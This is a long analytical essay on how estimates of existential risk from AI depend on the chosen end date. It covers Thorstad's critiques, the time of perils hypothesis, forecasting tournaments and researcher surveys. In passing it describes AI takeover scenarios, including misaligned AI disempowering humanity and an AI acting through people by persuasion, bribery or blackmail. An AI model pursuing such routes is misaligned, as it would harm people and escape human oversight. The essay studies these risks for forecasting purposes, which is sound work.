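A second paper, Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), criticises the use of cumulative risk in arguments about what to do. Its example comes from Bostrom, who imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for another billion years, or about 10¹⁶ future lives. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives.

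Thorstad points out that Bostrom's calculation works only if the reduction is in the cumulative risk over the whole billion years, or ten million centuries. The chance of surviving that long at a constant risk r per century is (1 − r) to the power of ten million. The next table shows how low r would have to be.

| Chance of surviving a billion years | Constant risk per century |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 1.8 in a million |
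| 1% | 4.6 in 10 million |
| 50% | 6.9 in 100 million |
| 90% | 1.1 in 100 million |

Even the first row, which matches Bostrom's tiny reduction, requires a risk per century of about 2 in a million. An even chance of surviving a billion years requires about 7 in 100 million. Ord's estimate for the present century, 1 in 6, is more than two million times that. Ending the dangers that humans create wouldn't be enough. People would also have to protect themselves from asteroids and supervolcanoes, because Ord's best guess for natural risks alone, 1 in 10,000 per century, is about 1,400 times too high for an even chance.

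Thorstad also objects that nobody alive today controls most of this risk. People can do something about the dangers of this century and perhaps the next few, but probably much less about those a million years away. He therefore describes keeping cumulative risk low as a coordination problem between generations. Suppose humanity aims for an average risk of one in a million per century, and our generation runs a risk of one in ten. A hundred thousand later generations would then have to run no risk to make up for it. Each would suffer only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, most of which would fall on people not yet born. Each might also prefer to spend its money on itself, and earlier generations could not stop it.

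The assumption about later generations can greatly change a cost estimate. Thorstad reworks an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of what it would cost to reduce the risk of extinction from biological weapons and accidents. They assumed that ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years if no such disaster happened, and that spending $250 billion would cut the biological risk by 1%. In one version of their model, each year of life saved costs $18 to $50. If humanity also faces a total existential risk of 20% in every century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending helps only in the present century, the cost rises again, to between $35,000 and $100,000. Thorstad compares these figures with about $100 per year of life for the best work in global health.

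These criticisms are persuasive if high risk persists, but much weaker if it doesn't. Ord's figures imply that humanity has a 3 in 5 chance of success if it gets through the first hundred years. On those figures, people can raise the overall chance of success by 1 in 100 million if they lower the risk for those hundred years by less than 2 in 100 million. Later generations don't need to make an unprecedented effort, because on Ord's view they will probably make the future safe anyway. Thorstad says that this paper mostly leaves the time of perils hypothesis aside, so it doesn't show that Bostrom's calculation is wrong for someone who accepts the hypothesis.

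Thorstad is right that cumulative risk over a billion years is a poor target for any one generation, but it can still be sensible to estimate. People estimate the chance of rain without being able to control it, and a forecaster can likewise estimate what later generations will choose, though with much less evidence.

### Were the figures ever meant as constant rates?

The simplest objection to the Simple Model is that hardly anyone believes it. Ord's 1 in 6 covers only 2020 to 2120, and the Oxford conference's 19% covers only 2008 to 2100. Ord's figure for the whole future also shows that he expected the danger to fall.

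Thorstad would accept much of this. His 2022 paper defines pessimism as a view about this century and presents the time of perils hypothesis as pessimists' best response. But he thinks they still need to argue for it. They believe risk is high today because people have invented technologies of unprecedented power. People will presumably invent still more powerful ones, so by the same reasoning, the danger should grow.

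He is right to ask for an argument, but both sides need one. A risk of 20% in every century, for as long as humanity lasts, is also a strong claim about the far future. As with the two coins in the discussion of hazard rates, each safe century would be evidence that the true risk was lower than we feared. A reader with no idea what happens after the transition should spread their belief over several possibilities, including a steady high risk, a slow decline and a sudden drop. The resulting risk over humanity's lifetime is well above the risk for this century, but below 100%.

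### Could aligned AI end the danger?

Many people who worry about AI also expect it to end the time of perils. On this view, if the first very powerful AI systems share human aims, they will prevent anyone from building dangerous ones and help with pandemics, wars and asteroids. The researcher Carl Shulman, quoted in a report on the time of perils by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, thinks that existential risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, partly because "Aligned AI blocks threats from misaligned AI". He puts the chance of reaching such a robust state above 50%. That is optimistic by the standards of the Simple Model, but it is compatible with a lifetime risk from all causes of nearly one half.

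Thorstad doesn't answer this argument. In a footnote to the 2022 paper, he mentions the idea that AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks, but says that a response would take more space than a paper allows. This is a large gap for anyone interested in AI risk, since this is the argument that the paper's readers are most likely to believe.

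Rethink Priorities examines it in detail. The report breaks the case for the overwhelming importance of reducing existential risk into 18 premises. Several of them concern the value of the future, such as whether animals and digital minds will have good lives, and don't affect the probability of catastrophe. Five are about whether aligned AI would keep the risk low:

- It is capable enough to deal with the other existential risks.
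- It can stop misaligned AI that someone builds later.
- It stays aligned indefinitely, through every upgrade and replacement.
- Nobody with harmful aims ever gets control of AI that simply does what its owner wants.
- No unknown danger appears that it can't handle.

The report gives reasons to doubt each. In biology, attack may turn out to be much easier than defence, and the only protection might then be more surveillance than people will accept. Aligned AI might be less capable than its misaligned rivals if developers have to trade some capability for safety. Its arrival could speed up an arms race and make a great-power war more likely. Even a very capable system might have no defence against some natural events, such as a gamma-ray burst.

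If each of the five premises had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, there would be a 59% chance that all five were true. At 99% each, that chance would be 95%. Rethink Priorities doesn't assign probabilities to the individual premises, but considers it reasonable to have low confidence in the whole case.

The length of the list may itself push the answer down, as with Carlsmith's six premises. The premises are also closely connected. A system that can find and stop every dangerous rival would probably also be good at protecting its own goals from interference and keeping criminals away from the controls. The report calls its premises placeholders and accepts that some may be unnecessary. The premise about staying aligned indefinitely seems to me the hardest to support, because no one has experience of keeping a complex institution faithful to its purpose for even a few thousand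 years. But people can copy software exactly and check the copies for errors, which they can't do with an institution.

### Could safety research outpace the danger?

Economic growth might also make the world safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked this out in a 2020 growth model, which Thorstad calls probably the best argument for the time of perils. In the model, some people produce goods to consume, C, and others produce safety, H. Each group's output depends on its number of workers and its level of technology. The hazard rate rises with consumption and falls with safety:

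hazard = constant × C^ε / H^β

The exponents ε and β measure how strongly the hazard responds to each. When people are poor, they put most of their effort into consumption, and the hazard can rise for a long time. As they get richer, another car or holiday adds less to their lives and survival becomes more valuable to them, so they move workers and scientists into safety. The risk rises and then falls, like pollution in some countries as they industrialise. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve.

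An example shows how this could make the lifetime risk finite. If both exponents are 1, and consumption doubles every century while the output of safety triples, the hazard falls by a third each century. Its total over all future time then equals three centuries at the starting level. If safety also only doubled, the hazard would never fall and catastrophe would eventually be certain.

Thorstad has several doubts about applying Aschenbrenner's model to AI. The model treats consumption as the source of danger. That is reasonable for climate change, where burning fuel does the damage, but the risks that worry pessimists most come from new technology. A society could hold its consumption steady and still build a dangerous AI. Technology also plays a different role from consumption in the model's equations, so Aschenbrenner's results may not hold if technology is the source of risk.

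Safety research can be dangerous too. Thorstad's example is asteroid deflection technology, which Ord and others hesitate to develop because people who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Some AI safety research may have the same problem, if making a system easier to control also makes it more useful and so speeds up development.

Lastly, he doubts whether people would behave as the model assumes. Aschenbrenner's result describes the best possible division of effort between consumption and safety. But each country would prefer the others to pay for protecting the world, and politicians look ahead to the next election. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that actual spending may fall short of the ideal. This seems a serious problem for AI in particular, because the danger may come within years, long before people are rich enough to lose interest in consumption.

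### Wisdom and space

Thorstad also considers the hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares humanity to an adolescent who is strong enough to get into serious trouble but not yet patient enough to avoid it, and suggests that it could acquire virtues such as prudence and unity. Thorstad replies that nobody has explained why this should happen, or how it could make the risk thousands of times lower. He uses unity as an example. China and India each contain more than 15% of the world's population, so a government that cared about everyone on Earth would care about less than seven times as many people as either country's government does now. Thorstad argues that even a twentyfold increase in concern about existential risk would be far from enough.

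This calculation is somewhat too simple. The risk needn't fall in proportion to a government's concern, and a world with a single government would also have no arms races. But Thorstad is right that appealing to "wisdom" doesn't yet explain how the risk would fall.

Settlements on other planets would help with natural disasters, since no asteroid will hit both Earth and Mars. Thorstad doubts they would help much with AI, because a system that had taken control of Earth would be unlikely to let a few colonists on Mars stop it. Colonies around distant stars might be safer, but establishing them would take many millennia, and the table of gains shows that even twenty centuries is too long for a dangerous period to last.

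### How sure a low lifetime figure has to be

The case for working on existential risk needs only a modest chance that the time of perils hypothesis is true. Rethink Priorities notes that someone could give the argument a 10% chance of being right and still calculate an enormous expected value, because so many lives are at stake. In Thorstad's table, a 10% chance of the 160v outcome has an expected value of 16v, much more than under the Simple Model.

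A low lifetime probability requires much more confidence that the danger will end. If there is a 10% chance that the danger ends soon and a 90% chance that it continues at 20% per century, the lifetime risk is above 90%. Someone who puts the lifetime risk from all causes at 20% must be at least 80% confident that humanity will reach lasting safety. The requirement is weaker for a figure about AI alone, since other disasters may come first. Even so, someone who is quite unsure about the time of perils can't give a low figure for "ever", though they can have excellent reasons to work on AI safety.

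### Surviving to 2070 and being safe by 2070

A figure with an end date avoids most of these questions about the far future. It can still mislead readers who assume that every outcome other than catastrophe is safe. The forecaster Eli Lifland raised this problem in a 2022 review of Carlsmith's report.

Lifland gave Carlsmith's six premises probabilities of 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30% by 2070. His estimate for an existential catastrophe involving AI in any way was about 35% to 40%. Lifland and Carlsmith both gave a 65% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070. Given that such systems are feasible, Lifland's figures imply a 46% risk of catastrophe, compared with 7.9% for Carlsmith's.

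Lifland thought the way Carlsmith set up the question made low answers more likely. The six premises describe a route to disaster, and the reader considers how likely the world is to follow it. Lifland suggested asking instead how likely we are to reach a state in which nobody will deploy AI systems that disempower humanity, much as good board game players think about how to reach a position from which they can expect to win. He gave one example of a fairly stable position on the way there, in which the main developers agree to slow down, safe AI systems watch for dangerous ones, and researchers use the time to solve the remaining problems.

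The two questions should have consistent answers, but they draw attention to different things. Readers of Carlsmith's premises tend to picture one system and ask whether it would take over. Lifland's question makes them think about every developer who could build such a system and every year in which one of them might.

Suppose ten developers can each build a system capable of disempowering humanity, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of deploying one that does. Any one of them has a 95% chance of avoiding this for fifty years. If their chances are independent, the probability that all ten avoid it is only 61%. More developers will probably join them as computing gets cheaper. To be safe, the world needs safeguards that cover all developers, including those that don't exist yet.

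In his reply, Carlsmith agreed that reaching a state where no one will deploy such systems matters, and said that his report could perhaps have emphasised it more. He objected to broadening the question further, because estimating the chance of a nearly ideal future would have meant considering the misuse of well-behaved AI, merely mediocre futures, and all existential risks unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted that those risks lay outside the report. He still thought it important, even for someone who considers only obvious catastrophes, to work out which states of the world would be stable enough to prevent them.

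I think they were both right, and a forecaster can combine their points by dividing the possible states of the world in 2070 into three: the catastrophe has happened, the world has become secure against this kind of catastrophe, or neither is true yet. Carlsmith's original 5% covers only the catastrophe. In another 35% of his futures, APS systems aren't feasible by 2070, so the danger he describes hasn't begun. In the remaining 60%, people can build such systems and no catastrophe has occurred, but some of those futures aren't secure either. Developers may have chosen to wait, or the world may depend on an agreement that could collapse in 2071.

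Suppose half of that 60% is secure, which leaves 65% of all futures unresolved. A later risk of 5% in those futures would raise the total from 5% to about 8%, and a later risk of 20% would raise it to 18%. The original estimate gives no basis for judging which total is closer to the truth.

For readers who expect the transition around 2030, a safe world in 2070 would be much more reassuring, because people would have lived with very capable AI for forty years and had time to discover many of the ways it can fail. But forty years without a catastrophe could also result from constant vigilance by a few companies and governments, and Rethink Priorities notes that the time of perils may last longer than Carlsmith's end date. To learn whether a forecaster thinks the danger will be over by 2070, we have to ask for the probability of security by then as well as the probability of catastrophe.

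## What forecasters say when asked about several end dates

To learn how forecasters spread the risk over time, someone has to ask the same people about several end dates. Single figures from different people can't show this, even when combined. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects three such figures from AI researchers. Hubinger put the risk at more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50% without naming a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Williams's estimate is the highest even though it covers the shortest period, so the end dates can't explain why the three differ.

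### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about several end dates in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The institute counted 80 experts and 89 superforecasters among the 169 participants. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. Participants worked in teams through four stages, wrote out their reasons and tried to change each other's minds. Hadshar gives the median answers about AI from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

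| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Human extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Death of over 10% of humans | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Death of over 10% of humans | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. The ratio shrinks with later end dates, but the difference grows, from 0.02 percentage points for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100.

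Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward the forecaster, so for dates after 2030 the institute used reciprocal scoring. Participants also predicted one another's forecasts and scored higher the closer they came. The best fifth of superforecasters on this measure had a median of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, and the best fifth of AI experts, only five people, had 0.24%. Both figures are far below the medians for their full groups. But superforecasters did well mainly because they predicted one another accurately, and Hadshar suggests this may be because they are a small circle who talk to each other a lot. Nobody yet knows whether people who score well on this measure also forecast accurately over decades.

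### The yearly rates behind the medians

Dividing the increase in each group's forecast from one date to the next by the number of years between them shows when the group expects the danger. For risks this small, the result is close to the hazard rate. The first period in the table is eight years, from the tournament to the end of 2030. The table also includes the superforecasters' forecasts of a nuclear catastrophe (0.50%, 1.83% and 4%) for comparison.

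| Average risk per year | Until 2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.007% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.0025% | 0.054% | 0.038% |
| AI kills over 10%, superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| AI kills over 10%, AI experts | 0.04% | 0.23% | 0.14% |
| Nuclear war kills over 10%, superforecasters | 0.06% | 0.07% | 0.04% |

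The superforecasters' rate for AI extinction rises almost fivefold after 2050, while the experts' rate falls by nearly a third. Judging by these numbers, the experts expected the risk to be highest before or around mid-century, and the superforecasters expected it to be highest later.

The nuclear row is nearly flat, as one would expect of a state risk. Extending the superforecasters' 0.50% by 2030 at a constant rate gives 4.8% by 2100, not far from the 4% they gave. The same method turns their 0.01% for an AI catastrophe by 2030 into about 0.1% by 2100, less than a twentieth of the figure they gave. The constant-rate conversion already looked doubtful for AI on theoretical grounds, and it also fails to reproduce these forecasters' AI estimates.

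The superforecasters' rate for AI disasters that kill a tenth of humanity falls slightly after 2050, even though their rate for extinction rises. Extinction makes up about 4% of their risk of a disaster on that scale before 2050, and a quarter of the risk added over the following fifty years. They seem to have expected later disasters to be more likely to kill everyone, but not more frequent. This fits the tournament teams' argument that millions of people live in very remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. For the experts, extinction makes up about a quarter of the added risk in both periods.

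All these rates come from group medians, so they may not match any one participant's view. Among the fifth of participants who did best on reciprocal scoring, the rate again rises after 2050 for superforecasters and falls for experts, but this group includes only five experts, which is too few to prove much.

### The follow-up with general AI by 2070

After the tournament, the institute asked some participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arisen by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world as much as that would. The unconditional row below covers only people who answered this follow-up, so its figures are lower than the tournament's.

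| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

Moving the end date from 2100 to 2200 triples the superforecasters' figure but raises the experts' by only a sixth. In these futures, AGI has existed for at least thirty years by 2100. The experts therefore seem to expect a fairly short transition whose outcome is mostly clear by 2100. The superforecasters put two thirds of the risk after 2100, which would fit either the slow catastrophes that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh describe or a long wait between AGI and AI able to kill everyone.

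The institute also asked for forecasts under a different assumption, that world output grows by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The superforecasters gave the same 1% and 3%, while the experts lowered their estimates to 3% and 5%.

Part of the rise from the unconditional 0.225% to 1% may come from people counting dangers other than AI, which weakens the comparison. Hadshar presents all the answers as risks from AI, but the follow-up question quoted there is about the probability of human extinction and doesn't mention a cause. In the tournament itself, the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes by 2100 was also 1%, with no assumption about AGI. The comparison between 2100 and 2200 is less affected, because the wording is identical for both dates.

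### How the tournament's short-run forecasts have fared

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that result and three language model benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups expected far more progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon from the air than has occurred, so they weren't cautious about technology in general.

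In the institute's results, the two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions, and participants' accuracy had no clear relationship to their views about long-term risk. The results therefore don't show that the experts' higher risk figures are more accurate. Someone who misjudged how fast AI would improve at mathematics could still be right that it won't cause a catastrophe.

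The errors bear more directly on timing. If AI is arriving sooner than a forecaster expected in 2022, some of the risk they placed after 2050 belongs before it, even if their view of the danger after arrival hasn't changed. The figures for 2030 and 2050 should then rise by a larger factor than the figure for 2100. The superforecasters' 0.03% by 2050 is the most sensitive to this shift, since their rate was still climbing steeply at that point. An early test will be whether Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

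### Slow and rapid progress in the 2026 panel

A more recent survey shows how much forecasts for each date depend on the expected pace of AI progress. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about AI catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, under two scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

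| Median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid figure divided by slow figure | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

Experts who expected more danger and those who expected less agreed that speed matters because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the 10% threshold, because some expected smaller accidents to lead to protective rules first.

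With rapid progress, the yearly risk is about 0.2% until 2050 and then halves. The forecasts no longer include the period of low risk before 2030 that both groups expected in the 2022 tournament. Yet half of the 10% risk still falls after 2050, at least twenty years after AI has overtaken the best humans. If these experts thought of AI as one short transition that decides the outcome, they should have put nearly all the risk before 2050. They may have had in mind wars and accidents that could keep happening for as long as powerful AI is widespread.

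Combining the two rows into one forecast requires a probability for each scenario, which the panel's earlier answers don't give. Its first survey asked experts what share of panellists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was closest to the truth, and the average answer was 23%. Someone who gives that scenario a 30% chance could predict that 10% of panellists will choose it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally treated such answers as probabilities of the scenario itself, and the institute corrected the text after critics pointed out the difference.

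The 2026 survey also asked about a much smaller event, AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by the end of 2050. The institute also asked forecasters to name the years by which the event would have a one-in-four chance and an even chance of having happened, if it happened at all. The median answers were 2031 and 2035. Combined with the 62%, these answers imply at least a 31% chance by 2035, so the experts placed half or more of the risk in the first nine years. By comparison, even in the rapid scenario, only a tenth of the century's risk of losing a tenth of humanity falls by 2030.

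### Concerned and sceptical forecasters over a thousand years

The longest horizon in any of these surveys comes from a smaller project in April and May 2023. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics read, argue and forecast for eight weeks. The concerned group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the two medians show how far apart these groups were and don't represent any wider population.

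The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. This is narrower than Ord's definition, since people living comfortably under permanent AI rule wouldn't count. The concerned group's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

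The participants also answered questions about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction by any route, the loss of half the world's population, or average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10. The table also shows the risk per century that the medians imply if none of these outcomes has already happened.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics | Concerned, per century | Sceptics, per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
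| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 43% | 10% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% | 4.6% | 13% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% | | |

The concerned group put about nine tenths of the risk before 2100, so moving the end date beyond that hardly changes their estimate. Extending the horizon by nine centuries quadruples the sceptics' estimate. The concerned group's forecasts fit the time of perils hypothesis, at least for AI, because the risk they forecast per century falls by a factor of about 200. The risk the sceptics forecast also falls eventually, but only after peaking in the twenty-second century.

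The sceptics' three periods add up to 39.6%, not 30%. This isn't an arithmetical mistake. The institute took the median separately for each answer, and the middle person on one question need not be the middle person on the next. (The 40% and 30% come from a further question about the chance that none of these things happens, where the medians were 60% and 70%.) A small example shows the effect:

| Forecaster | First period | Second period | Total |
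|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Ben | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Cleo | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Each forecaster's estimates for the two periods add up to that forecaster's total, but the median estimates for the two periods sum to 40%, while the median total is 20%. The implied rates in this section have the same weakness, so their general shape is more reliable than their exact values.

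### What narrows the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the two groups disagree less when asked about a longer horizon and a broader set of outcomes. That comparison changes both the horizon and the outcomes, but the published medians can be used to partly separate their effects.

| Question | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 19.9 |
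| Broader bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27.4 |
| Broader bad outcomes by 3023 | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

Measured as a ratio, most of the narrowing comes from broadening the event, since the ratio drops from 167 to less than 5 in the second row while the end date stays at 2100. Measured in percentage points, broadening the event widens the gap, and only the longer horizon narrows it. Much of the sceptics' 30% may consist of futures in which people survive but live badly, so the 40% and 30% don't show that the groups nearly agree about AI driving humanity to extinction within a thousand years.

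The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.02%. For a large drop in well-being by the same date through human misuse of AI, the sceptics' median was 4%, higher than the concerned group's 2%.

### Why the sceptics expect the danger later

The sceptics put the chance that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 at 90%, and the concerned group put it at 88%. But the concerned group's median estimate of the year in which AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". Some participants added that such a change needn't be bad.

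So the sceptics expected AI to outperform people at nearly all mental work and then to take another 350 years or more to become the dominant power. They gave several reasons for the delay:

- The few tasks that AI can't do may be important ones, as with self-driving cars, which managed most driving long before they could handle all of it.
- Power over the physical world needs robots, and physical skill has been harder for machines than reasoning.
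- AI may run out of useful training data, since reading text can teach it only so much.
- People may build powerful AI and choose not to use it widely. The sceptics gave this a 20.4% chance by 2100, against 4% for the concerned group.

Rosenberg and colleagues quote one sceptic, under the pseudonym James, whose answer would have been very different for later centuries. He expected superhuman AI to take a long time to build, more time to become misaligned, and a long time after that to kill everyone. Such delays lower the probability of catastrophe by 2100 but not the probability that it ever happens. The concerned group replied that human-level AI would speed up AI research, and that an AI could act in the physical world without robots by persuading, bribing or blackmailing people.

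Other sceptics doubted the danger itself. They expected AI to remain a tool like the internet, merge gradually with humanity, or stay under the control of human institutions and other AI systems. A later end date raises the estimates of people with these views much less. The Forecasting Research Institute considers its explanation of the sceptics' long gap preliminary.

Economic and physical lag seems to be the reason best supported by the participants' other forecasts. The concerned group's median probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070 was 43%. The sceptics' median was 2%, and the highest sceptic's forecast was below the lowest in the concerned group. Both groups expected AI to become very capable this century, but they disagreed about how quickly capable AI would change the world. That disagreement affects a risk estimate for 2100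 much more than one for 3023.

### Full probability curves from 2020

In principle, a forecaster can give a complete curve, with a probability for every year. In 2020, users of LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in AI risk, tried this for existential catastrophes from all causes. By late September, eight people had posted curves. The average of these curves gave a 19.3% chance of catastrophe before 2120, with 2040 as the most dangerous year.

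Several participants described drawing their curves in nearly the same way. They multiplied their forecast of when AGI would arrive by the chance that it would go badly, often about 50%, and added a small amount for other dangers. The peak in 2040 therefore mostly reflects when they expected AGI to arrive. One forecaster reduced the 50% for later arrivals, reasoning that people would have had longer to learn what they were doing. Another started from Ord's 1 in 6 and lowered it slightly, so the 19.3% average isn't independent confirmation of Ord's figure, even though the two are close.

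One participant's curve made a catastrophe in the 2030s seven times as likely as one in the 2090s, and they doubted that their evidence was strong enough to justify that ratio. But treating all decades as equally likely seemed just as bad to them, because the same argument would apply to the 2190s and 2290s, and most of the risk would end up in the distant future.

The thread contains no estimate of lifetime risk. The drawing tool stopped at 2120, so a user who thought a catastrophe would never happen had to put that probability after 2120 and explain it in a note. The remaining 80.7% of the average curve therefore combines "later" with "never".

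### Survey questions with and without a time limit

A 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), comes closest to directly testing the effect of the end date. One group of respondents gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A second group answered the same question with "within the next 100 years" added. A third group gave the probability, with no time limit, that human inability to control advanced AI would cause such an outcome. A separate question asked people to assume that human-level AI would exist and to divide 100% among possible long-run effects, from extremely good to extremely bad.

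| Question | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Inability to control AI, no time limit | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects | 2,704 | 9.0% | 5% |

Adding the time limit left the median at 5% and lowered the mean by 1.8 percentage points. The answers vary so widely that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten. The true effect on the mean could plausibly be anything from zero to nearly 4 points.

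Other changes in the wording mattered more. The third question got a higher answer than the first, even though losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment. Perhaps a specific cause is easier to imagine. The mean answer to the last question was a little over half that of the first, even though the last question assumes that human-level AI arrives and gives extinction only as an example of an extremely bad effect, both of which should raise the answer. Respondents had to divide 100% among good and bad outcomes, which probably reminded them of the good ones.

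Researchers still ask the question without a time limit. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered it. Their typical answer was about 10%, twice the AI researchers' median from 2023.

### Do people respond to the end date at all?

One of two possible explanations for the AI Impacts result is that respondents thought carefully and concluded that almost all the risk falls within the next hundred years. Someone who expects human-level AI around the middle of this century and a fairly quick transition afterwards could reasonably give similar answers for "within 100 years" and "ever". In the same survey, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within thirty years of reaching human level.

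Alternatively, respondents may have ignored the time limit. A busy researcher asked for the chance of extinction within a century may answer a simpler question, such as how dangerous AI seems, and write 5% with or without the limit. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. The survey can't distinguish the two explanations, because a thoughtful respondent and an inattentive one could both give 5% twice. A better test would give one group a limit of ten years and another a hundred. Most theories of AI risk imply quite different answers for those periods, so equal medians would be strong evidence of inattention.

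The tournament participants certainly responded to dates. The AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 150 times their median for 2030. But a single question asked them about 2030, 2050 and 2100, and they spent months on their forecasts. Seeing the dates together makes it obvious that the later figures should be higher, and may even encourage people to exaggerate the differences. Even so, one participant later complained of careless answers that made an event more likely by 2030 than by 2050, though a few such answers would have little effect on a median.

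The form in which people answer can matter far more than the date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites an experiment by the tournament's organisers in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI in two ways. Those who first saw example odds for other unlikely events gave estimates that were lower by a factor of nearly a million. The effect is probably smaller for AI researchers and superforecasters, who are more used to small probabilities, but changing the end date did not move estimates nearly as much in any of these surveys.

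Whether an estimate can be converted to another time horizon depends on how it was obtained. If a forecaster gave probabilities for several dates at once, the differences between them give some indication of when that person expects the danger, and interpolating is reasonable. A single answer to a survey question that includes the phrase "within the next 100 years" is weaker evidence about timing. Converting that answer into yearly rates or a figure for 2050 treats the time limit as more precise than the respondent may have intended.

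## How delays and risk limits look under different end dates

Delaying the AI transition can lower the estimated risk of a catastrophe by a given year without lowering the chance that one ever happens. If developers may run only a limited amount of risk each month, the total risk still depends on how many months the limit applies.

### Postponed or prevented

Suppose the transition would come in 2040 with a conditional risk of 20%, but an international agreement delays it until 2080. By then, AI may be no safer, or forty more years of research may have halved the conditional risk.

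| | Risk by 2070 | Risk by 2100 | Lifetime risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Delay to 2080, AI no safer | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Delay to 2080, conditional risk halved | 0% | 10% | 10% |

Both delays look completely effective if we count only the risk up to 2070, although the first just moves the danger ten years past that end date. The figures for 2100 differ, but they wouldn't if the agreement lasted until 2110. To judge a delay, we need an end date well after the delayed transition, or separate estimates of the conditional risk with and without the delay.

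Waiting also prolongs exposure to other dangers. Ord's figures for everything except AI come to about 8.7% per century. If that risk is spread evenly and a successful AI transition would end it, waiting from 2040 to 2080 adds a 3.6% chance of some other catastrophe. If the conditional risk from AI is still 20% in 2080, the delay raises the lifetime risk from all causes, counted from 2040, from 20% to 22.9%. If the conditional risk has halved by then, the total falls to 13.2%. The total stays at 20% if forty years of research lower the conditional risk to 17%.

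The AI that people use during the delay may be dangerous too. In Gan's scenario, AI that can fully automate software engineering carries a state hazard of 0.00235 a month. If people used it for forty years and safety research achieved nothing, the risk would reach 68%. But if research cut the hazard by 8.3% every month, as Gan assumes for the usual level of effort, the risk would stay below 3% however long the delay lasted. A long delay is therefore much safer if it begins before such AI exists, or if safety research makes steady progress during it.

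### What a year of waiting gains and costs

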